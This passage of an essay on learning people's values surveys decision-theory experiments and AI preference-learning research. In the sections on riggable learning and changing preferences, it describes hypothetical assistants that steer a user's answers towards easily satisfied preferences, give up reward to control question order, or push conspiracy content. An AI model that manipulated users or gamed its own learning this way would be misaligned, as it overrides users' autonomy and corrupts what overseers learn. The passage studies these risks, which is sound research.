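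Suppose the assistant manages some of her savings. The table shows how much better or worse each action is than leaving the money where it is, judged by the preferences she reports after each order.

| Action | Safe argument first | Risky argument first | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything to a risky fund | −8 | 20 | 6 | −8 |
| Move half | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Move a little | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
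| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Maximising the average** favours moving everything. This rule always produces a decision, but the result depends on how many procedures of each kind the designer runs, as it does when a learner pools different wordings. With three safe-first versions to one risky-first version, the rule would favour moving half. It also assumes that 20 points after one order mean the same as 20 points after the other, so a procedure that makes people express themselves more strongly will have more influence on the average.

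**Acting only where all procedures agree** rules out moving everything, because Maria would object to it after one of the orders. Moving half or moving a little would both be acceptable. The risk is that no action will be left, because extra procedures can only remove acceptable actions, just as they can only remove Bernheim and Rangel's rankings. If a third procedure left Maria thinking that any change was a mistake, the assistant could not move anything. Sometimes doing nothing is a serious choice too, as it would be for the doctor with an unconscious patient.

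Agreement between sets of values can also be defined in more than one way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch game to people who cannot compare some of their options, perhaps because they have several sets of values in mind. One of the paper's rules discards an option only if some other option beats it on every set of values. In Maria's case, that rules out only the option of leaving the money alone. Another rule keeps only the options that are best on at least one set of values. Maria could then move everything or move a little, but the rule would discard moving half, which might be the most sensible compromise.

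**Limiting the worst case** favours moving a little. It protects Maria from large losses, but one odd procedure can determine the result. A strict version would also stop the assistant from asking questions, even when the answer would settle the matter. In the example at the start of this section, the worst result of acting is −12, the worst result of asking is −2 (when the answer is no), and doing nothing is always worth 0, so the assistant would do nothing.

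Neth describes less extreme theories, which give bad outcomes extra weight but still count the others. They too can recommend avoiding information, because they give extra weight to the chance that it will mislead. Some of these theories drop the independence axiom, which the Allais pattern violates. A learner designed to share the risk attitudes of people who show that pattern might therefore be less willing to find out what those people want.

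None of these rules suits every decision. The average works reasonably well for small choices that are easy to undo, such as where to sit in a restaurant. The case for requiring agreement is stronger when mistakes are permanent. Neth repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that could stop climate change with a plan that turns the sky orange for good. Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open also supports requiring agreement in such cases.

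### When the learner chooses how to ask

An AI system that learns people's values by asking them questions has to choose the wording and order of those questions. Because these choices can affect people's answers, the system may be able to choose the answer it gets.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child can ask only one parent, and banking is easier to succeed in than medicine. A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's actions can change what it should expect to learn, and *unriggable* if they can't. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts beyond the learner's control already determine the answer, so its actions can only reveal it.

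| What the parents would say | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows it | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same with both parents, but the actual answers may differ |
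| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |

Maria's assistant could be in the first position. Suppose Maria always sides with the argument she hears first. The assistant is good at finding safe investments, so it can score 10 by satisfying a preference for safety but only 6 by satisfying a preference for risk. If it chooses the order, it will present the argument for safety first and score 10. If a fair coin toss fixes the order beforehand, it can expect to score 8.

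Losing the 2 points doesn't make Maria worse off. The 10 measures how well the assistant satisfied a preference it had steered her towards, so it can't be compared with what she would have gained from the other preference.

The assistant would also accept a loss to keep control of the order. If putting safety first meant a delay that took 3 points off the score whatever Maria preferred, the assistant would still score 7, compared with 6 for putting risk first without a delay. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because the delay is worse under either preference. They proved that a learner that maximises its score never does this if its learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the learner will do it for some relabelling of the goals being learned.

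They also found that learners can avoid questions or ask pointless ones. In a simulation based on the career example, an agent could collect money worth 10 to a banker or a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor, and lost 0.1 for each step. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither. Its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers until it asked, and going straight for the money scored 4.9 by that mixture. This scored −0.1 by the doctor's standard, while going straight for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. When the agent knew that its mother would say "banker", it walked over to ask her anyway and scored 9.5, when going straight for the money would have scored 9.9 by the banker's standard. Maria's assistant might similarly skip the second order once the first had produced the preference that was easier to satisfy.

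### What a coin toss can fix

Tossing a coin beforehand stops the assistant from choosing the order, so it no longer has a reason to give anything up for that choice. The toss has to be final. If the assistant could cancel one session after seeing that the case for risk came first and have the coin tossed again, Maria would hear the case for safety first three times in four, and the assistant's expected score would rise to 9.

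Someone other than the assistant must also set the rest of the procedure. An assistant that writes both arguments could make the case for safety so strong that Maria favours safety in either order, which would bring the score back to 10. It might get a similar result by choosing when to talk to her or when to stop.

A process that is unriggable in the technical sense can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a machine that plays chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and normally has the goal of making its own side win. Before the toss, it can change that goal to making the other side win. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the machine will make the change, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

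A fair toss also doesn't reveal what Maria wants, because it gives her one of two preferences at random, and she would have rejected either one if she had heard the arguments in the other order. A learner that treated the result as final would be as overconfident as before, so it still needs to record what happens in both orders.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making learning uninfluenceable by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened without the learner. An AI whose goal is whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself, but its message makes no difference if the goal is what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on. Maria's assistant could aim at the choices she would have made under a fixed list of procedures, including both orders, if it had never spoken to her. It would then treat what she tells it as evidence about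 those choices, and its estimate would still include the conflicts between them.

In the simulation, the agent with this kind of goal did better, but the researchers had built that goal into the scoring by deciding that the mother's answer was correct. The ordinary agent asked whichever parent was nearer. When the parents' answers were independent, it scored 2.45 on average, against 5.0 for the other agent. Somebody still has to decide which procedures belong on Maria's list, and the learner has to predict answers that she may never give.

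The learner may also be able to manipulate its own uncertainty. In the act-or-ask example, an assistant that is 60% confident can expect 4.0 points, and one that is 90% confident can expect 7.8. If it calculates its confidence from how closely the procedures agree, it can raise its expected score by choosing two procedures that are nearly identical. A learner that correctly accounted for how it chose them would gain no confidence this way. But the statistical intervals described earlier assume a random sample of procedures, which is false when the learner picks procedures to raise its score.

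### Preferences that change over time

Even if the way the assistant asks is fixed, it can still change Maria's preferences between questions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them once he believed them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

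They compared eight goals that a system might have when preferences change. Each goal either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be practical. Five of them show the range.

| Preferences used to judge the system | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| Those they end up with | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
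| Those they started with | Can lock them into views they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up the chance to help them improve on those views |
| All those they could come to have | May permit only inaction |

The last goal applies the agreement rule to a person's possible selves, so the system may act only if every one of them would consider the action at least as good as doing nothing. This allows some influence, such as lessons the person would approve of both before and after receiving them, but it permits no action in the conspiracy example. Each of the other seven goals can make a system's existence harmful by the standards of at least one possible self.

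Carroll and colleagues point out that the same payoffs can describe welcome influence if the story is different. The payoffs alone therefore don't show whether a change was legitimate, and Maria's answers don't show whether an argument informed her or merely pushed her.

Planning for a shorter period is only a partial remedy. A system that considers one session at a time can't gain from slowly building a habit, but it can still use clickbait, which wins attention immediately and loses the user's trust later. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes removing an incentive to influence people from hiding it. Designers can remove it by limiting what the system can do to people, or perhaps by penalising influence. They can hide it by having the system plan as if its actions had no effect on, say, a person's opinions. An assistant with a hidden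 incentive might still change Maria's mind, but it would not choose its actions to do so.

### Choosing the most informative question

A learner that can ask only a few questions should choose them carefully, and researchers are getting better at automating the choice. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person teaches a robot arm by demonstration. Someone showing it how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to people. The robot infers which aspects of the task the person neglected, then asks them to choose between two movements that differ in those aspects. It picks the pair for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty most.

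In simulations, this did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. The robot can also tell the person which aspects to focus on. In a study with real users, the better-aimed questions and the explanations each helped the robot learn what people wanted, and using both helped more.

Choosing questions to gain information is safer in one respect than choosing them to raise the final score. The learner gains as much information from an answer that makes its task hard as from an equally surprising one that makes it easy, so it has no reason to favour the easy one. But the robot writes the explanation, which is part of the procedure. Merker and colleagues' model assumes that people who are told to focus on one aspect will ignore the others when they answer. This focus helps when someone has overlooked something they care about, but it could decide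 the result when they are weighing one consideration against another.

A learner that ignores procedure effects will also misjudge which questions are informative. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to each of the two options being the one Maria prefers, which is one bit of uncertainty. Her answers are 90% consistent when the case for safety comes first, and the learner treats them as 90% reliable. It would then expect one question to remove about half its uncertainty (0.53 bits). But if her answer depends only on which case comes first, it reveals nothing about which option she prefers.

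The learner could instead choose which options to compare, while a schedule it cannot alter sets the order, the wording and whether an explanation appears. Some comparisons would appear both with and without the explanation, and any difference between the resulting choices would count as procedure uncertainty. This works only if nobody changes the schedule to suit the learner. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. If Maria could change the schedule halfway through, her assistant would again have an incentive to influence her.

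## Should users choose which way to correct themselves?

A learner that finds a conflict in someone's answers could show them the conflict and let them decide what to change. If Maria's choices follow the Allais pattern but she also accepts the sure-thing principle, she has four ways to respond.

| Response | First problem | Second problem | The principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the first choice | Risky | Risky | Kept |
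| Change the second choice, as Savage did | Safe | Safe | Kept |
| Give up the principle | Safe | Risky | Dropped |
| Leave everything alone | Safe | Risky | Kept, but still broken |

She gives up choosing the direction of correction, and the learner can't work it out from the principle. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. At least one choice has to change to make the preferences consistent, but the inconsistency doesn't show which one. In Maria's case, under the first two rows of the table, an assistant would do opposite things with her money, so an assistant that simply enforced the principle would have to decide for her how much risk she likes.

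### Keeping the rule and changing the choices

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave all these options to 110 people, most of them students at Ohio State University. Participants first chose which general rules they wanted to follow when choosing between lotteries. Each rule they selected would determine a later choice for them, possibly for real money, so they had a reason to select only rules they agreed with. Six rules were standard axioms of decision theory, and another six were their opposites (for example, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A). People selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

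They then made 33 choices of a kind known to produce violations. Of the people who had selected independence, 75% broke it at least once. For the other five axioms, the figure ranged from 24% to 85%. Selecting an axiom didn't seem to help people follow it. They broke the axioms they had selected 30% of the time and the others 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, the researchers showed people each rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. A shorter online version with 500 people tested independence again.

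| Rule broken | Cases | Changed choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Shared outcomes don't matter | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed the choices and dropped the rule as well.)

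When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict, they kept the axiom about four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. This is hard to accept for independence because, as the last two rows show, people who had selected its opposite, a rule that hardly anyone would defend, stood by it just as often as others stood by independence. Some of them may have been confused or liked following any rule they had picked. The first stage is better evidence for independence, since 75% of the online group selected it and only 25% selected its opposite.

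The online version also included a test of reflective thinking. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped independence (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). So if a learner were designed to follow the more reflective people, this result would not justify favoring independence.

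The second row of the table comes closest to Savage's case, because its rule is in effect the sure-thing principle. In 12 of the 22 cases people changed their choices to follow the rule, and nobody dropped it. But the researchers did not analyse whether the revised choices were more cautious or bolder, so we don't know whether these people ended up taking the safe option twice or the risky option twice.

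### Second thoughts about retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary retirement investments, with the same choices shown in seven formats. One format showed a gamble in two stages, each with a 50% chance, and another showed the overall 25% chances. Independence is hard to explain to people who haven't studied it, so the researchers broke it into six simpler rules. Under each rule, a student should make the same choice in two of the formats.

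Whenever two answers conflicted, the students said whether it made sense to choose differently. If they thought it didn't, they could settle on either option, keep both answers after all, or reverse both. As a placebo, the researchers also asked them to reconsider some pairs of answers that already matched.

The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs towards consistency but changed only 1.9% of the matching ones. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the number possible.

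The placebo shows that people don't change their answers merely because someone asks them to look again, but it can't show whether they change them because someone has pointed out a conflict, since the matching pairs had no conflict to point out. Students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and Benjamin and colleagues concede that the word hints at an error. Corresponding options also had the same letter across formats, which may have suggested that the answers ought to match.

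Conflicts over one rule did not decline (13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end). Under this rule, a choice between safe and risky investments at age 50 should not depend on whether the person is also deciding, at 35, to pass up a safe investment. Some people may care about what they gave up earlier. The researchers tested a simple theory of this kind, which predicted that passing up a sure sum would make people bolder, but about as many became more cautious. The same prompts had no effect here, so pressure to be consistent probably doesn't explain all of the improvement on the other rules.

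When asked why they had revised an answer, students said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret the second reason to mean that the students understood their preferences better, but taken literally, it means that the procedure changed their preferences.

If revising brings people closer to lasting preferences, their final answers in the two sessions should agree more than their first answers did. Agreement rose only slightly, from 68.1% to 72.2%. Even among students who saw the same sums of money both times, the final answers agreed only 77.7% of the time. So people can remove most of the contradictions from their answers in one session and still make more than a fifth of the choices differently a few weeks later.

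### The case for letting people choose

If people have authority over their own values, they should decide which of their answers misrepresents those values. Their choice is also evidence that the learner can't easily get elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues found no format in which students' first answers reliably matched their final ones, and students didn't tend to revise towards the answers they had given in the simpler formats. These findings give designers little reason to trust the answer to the clearest version of a problem instead of asking the user.

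A learner can't assume that people will keep the general rule either. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), 62 people explained inconsistencies among everyday statements about topics like economics and psychology. They mostly kept the particular fact and modified or dropped the general rule, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects more often kept the rule. One reason may be that people can change their own choices but can't change a fact they have just read. Asking people for an explanation also encourages them to look for an exception.

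Declining to choose a direction can be informative too. When the Cornell students left a conflict in place, they said 56.8% of the time that the two situations were different, and 24.9% of the time that some options were equally good to them. A learner should respond differently to these reasons. In the first case, its model of the person has left out something they care about, but in the second it can probably pick either option. Nielsen and Rehbeck also cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a person can sensibly keep both a general rule and a choice that breaks it.

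### Did Savage reason, or did his preference just change?

A correction seems to deserve more weight if the person reasoned their way to it. The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can reason their way to a correction simply by recognising that they have broken a requirement of rationality. He describes reasoning as consciously moving from existing attitudes to a new one by a rule that seems right. Reasoning of this kind can add a preference but can't remove one.

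Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's step from the table of tickets to the safe option counts as reasoning by Broome's standard. He started from two attitudes, a preference for the sure gift on the first eleven tickets and indifference on the rest, and he didn't need to think about what rationality requires. But the step left him with two opposite preferences in the same problem. Dietrich and colleagues think the old one faded automatically, without his reasoning it away. Savage described something similar when he found that his preferences ran in a circle. On inspection, he wrote, at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

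Savage's revision was therefore partly reasoning and partly a change that happened to him. The preference for the sure gift was also a gut reaction, so the conclusion was no more secure than the intuition it replaced. Dietrich and colleagues trace both intuitions to the same tendency to see the step from 0% to 1% as larger than the step from 89% to 90%. The table draws attention to the first step and the original wording to the second, and Savage never explained why the first was the right one to look at.

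They also distinguish two meanings of "error". For Savage, the error was a preference he no longer approved of. Economists who want to correct people's mistakes for them need a stronger kind of error, a fault by standards almost everyone accepts, such as a slip in arithmetic. Savage's account gives a learner good reason to record that Savage now endorses the safe option, but no reason to make the same correction for Maria.

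### Steering the correction

As Bernheim and Rangel warned, asking people which of their answers should count only adds another choice, which the menu's wording, order and default can also influence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people who did nothing kept their conflicting answers, whereas the online version required an active decision. People left 47% of independence conflicts unchanged in the laboratory and 40% online. This is only weak evidence about defaults, because the two groups were recruited differently and their overall pattern of responses did not differ significantly.

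Tiredness had a clearer effect. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of letting a rule make it, so they selected more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

Benjamin and colleagues object that Nielsen and Rehbeck never presented their subjects with a case against the axioms. A simple rule can look appealing on its own, and people may think of reasons to break it, such as the regret of losing a sure million, only when they face a particular gamble. Some of the Osnabrück subjects did read such a case, and the group as a whole did not move towards the principle.

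People may also choose whichever answer they already hold. If Maria sees her conflicting answers just after one of the hearings, she will probably call the answer from the other hearing the mistake. Her correction would merely repeat the order effect, and a learner that counted it as independent evidence would become too confident.

One remedy is to vary the order of the menu and to ask people which way they would correct themselves both before and after they see the arguments. Benjamin and colleagues randomised which of the two conflicting choices appeared at the top of the screen, so a general preference for the top one can't explain which way people revised. But randomising the order doesn't remove the influence of features that every version of the menu shares, such as the word "but". Some people should therefore see a neutral wording that doesn't imply they have anything to fix.

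Before Maria hears the arguments, the assistant could ask her what it should do if their order changes her mind. It might offer to follow her latest answer, take the more cautious option, or leave her savings alone. She wouldn't yet know which side each rule would favour. But she would be judging a conflict she had never experienced, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's results suggest that people often don't keep to such advance commitments. Everyone in their independence row had selected the rule beforehand, yet when they saw the conflict, they changed their choices to fit it only 34% of the time.

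After the arguments, Maria would know more but would also have a side to defend. If she gives the same instruction both times, and people who see the menu in another order respond similarly, the assistant has fairly good grounds for following it. If her instructions differ, it should add the difference to its procedure uncertainty and look for an action consistent with both instructions.

Benjamin and colleagues also suggest asking people whether they want to change a revised answer back. People who revised to please the experimenter might change back just as readily. But changing back would restore the inconsistency, so people who simply dislike being inconsistent would refuse. A sharper test would offer the opposite correction, inviting someone who had settled on the safe option in both Allais problems to take the risky option in both. Both pairs are consistent, so a wish for consistency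 doesn't favor either, and a person who keeps the safe options probably has some other reason.

### Preferences about being influenced

The learner could also ask people how they want it to influence them, if at all. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that systems that recommend films, news or products need this information. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. They may welcome a change that comes from learning but object to the same change if it comes from manipulation.

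Some proposed remedies for manipulation discourage a system from shifting people's tastes at all, or judge it by the tastes people would have had without it. Ashton and Franklin reply that some users want their tastes to change. They suggest that the system predict how a recommendation will affect someone and ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also tell users what it has inferred about their tastes, so that they can correct it. For example, someone who has watched several musicals from the 1970s might say that this was a passing whim.

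Maria might agree to hear new facts from her assistant but not repeated appeals to fear. She might let it argue against her present view if it argued equally hard in favor of that view. Such instructions would give the assistant a standard for legitimate influence, which her choices alone can't supply.

Ashton and Franklin describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences: a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They give no evidence that meta-preferences withstand changes in the order or wording of a question. They also admit that a system could deliberately change a person's meta-preferences and then alter their tastes with apparent permission. Asking for consent doesn't make a riggable learning process safe if the learner can influence whether people consent.

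### A conversation that the user ends

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) introduces a system that gives users some control over their own reflection. The user names a value, such as respect, and comments on a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model then lists features the user may be relying on and others they might consider. If this changes the user's mind, they go back to the examples. Once the user confirms that their view is stable, the system asks them about cases that are hard for it to classify. The language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases as that user would.

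In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. The system matched their judgments 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger, and the figures were 65% and 53%. But reflection isn't always the best use of a person's time, since an ordinary model trained on 30 labelled cases from each person reached 79% in the second study.

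The conversation also influenced participants' views. In interviews, several participants in the first study said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider or revise what they meant by respect. Participants labelled the test cases after this conversation, so the system's accuracy measures how well it predicted a view it had helped to form. It could score well by drawing out what people already thought or by persuading them to think something easier to predict. Blair and colleagues could distinguish these two explanations by having some people label the cases beforehand and by randomly varying which alternatives the system suggests. Asking participants again a week later would test whether the views they had declared stable had changed.

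### Training people to fit the learner

An engineer can also remove inconsistencies by teaching people to answer in the way the learner expects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this in a video game in which a vehicle gains and loses points. It tried changing the question, displaying the relevant totals on the screen, and training people to calculate them. Ten people learned to compare routes by the points collected, and another ten by how far each route fell short of the best possible play. Both groups then followed their method much more closely than untrained people did.

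The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what people wanted. This is plausible because they had told the players what each event in the game was worth. Maria has no such point values. If her assistant trained her to ignore shared outcomes before asking about the Allais problems, she might become perfectly consistent, but nobody could tell whether the training had clarified her preference or replaced it.

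Even in the game, conformity did not guarantee a better result. The learner reached near-optimal play less often with answers from people trained to compare routes by points collected than with answers from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what such comparisons can reveal about the underlying rewards. It was also hard to control how the training influenced people. When they switched to a different game, only the simpler method, counting points, carried over. In another experiment, the researchers reworded a question to get people to judge routes by their expected outcomes, but the clearest effect was to make them judge by the quality of the decisions.

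The paper ends with a suggestion much closer to the proposal to vary procedures. A learner could deliberately collect several sets of answers, each under a different theory of how people compare outcomes. For example, judging a lottery ticket by its result shows that winning is better than losing, while judging the decision to buy it shows that buying was unwise. These answers are compatible as long as the learner keeps track of which question each one answers.
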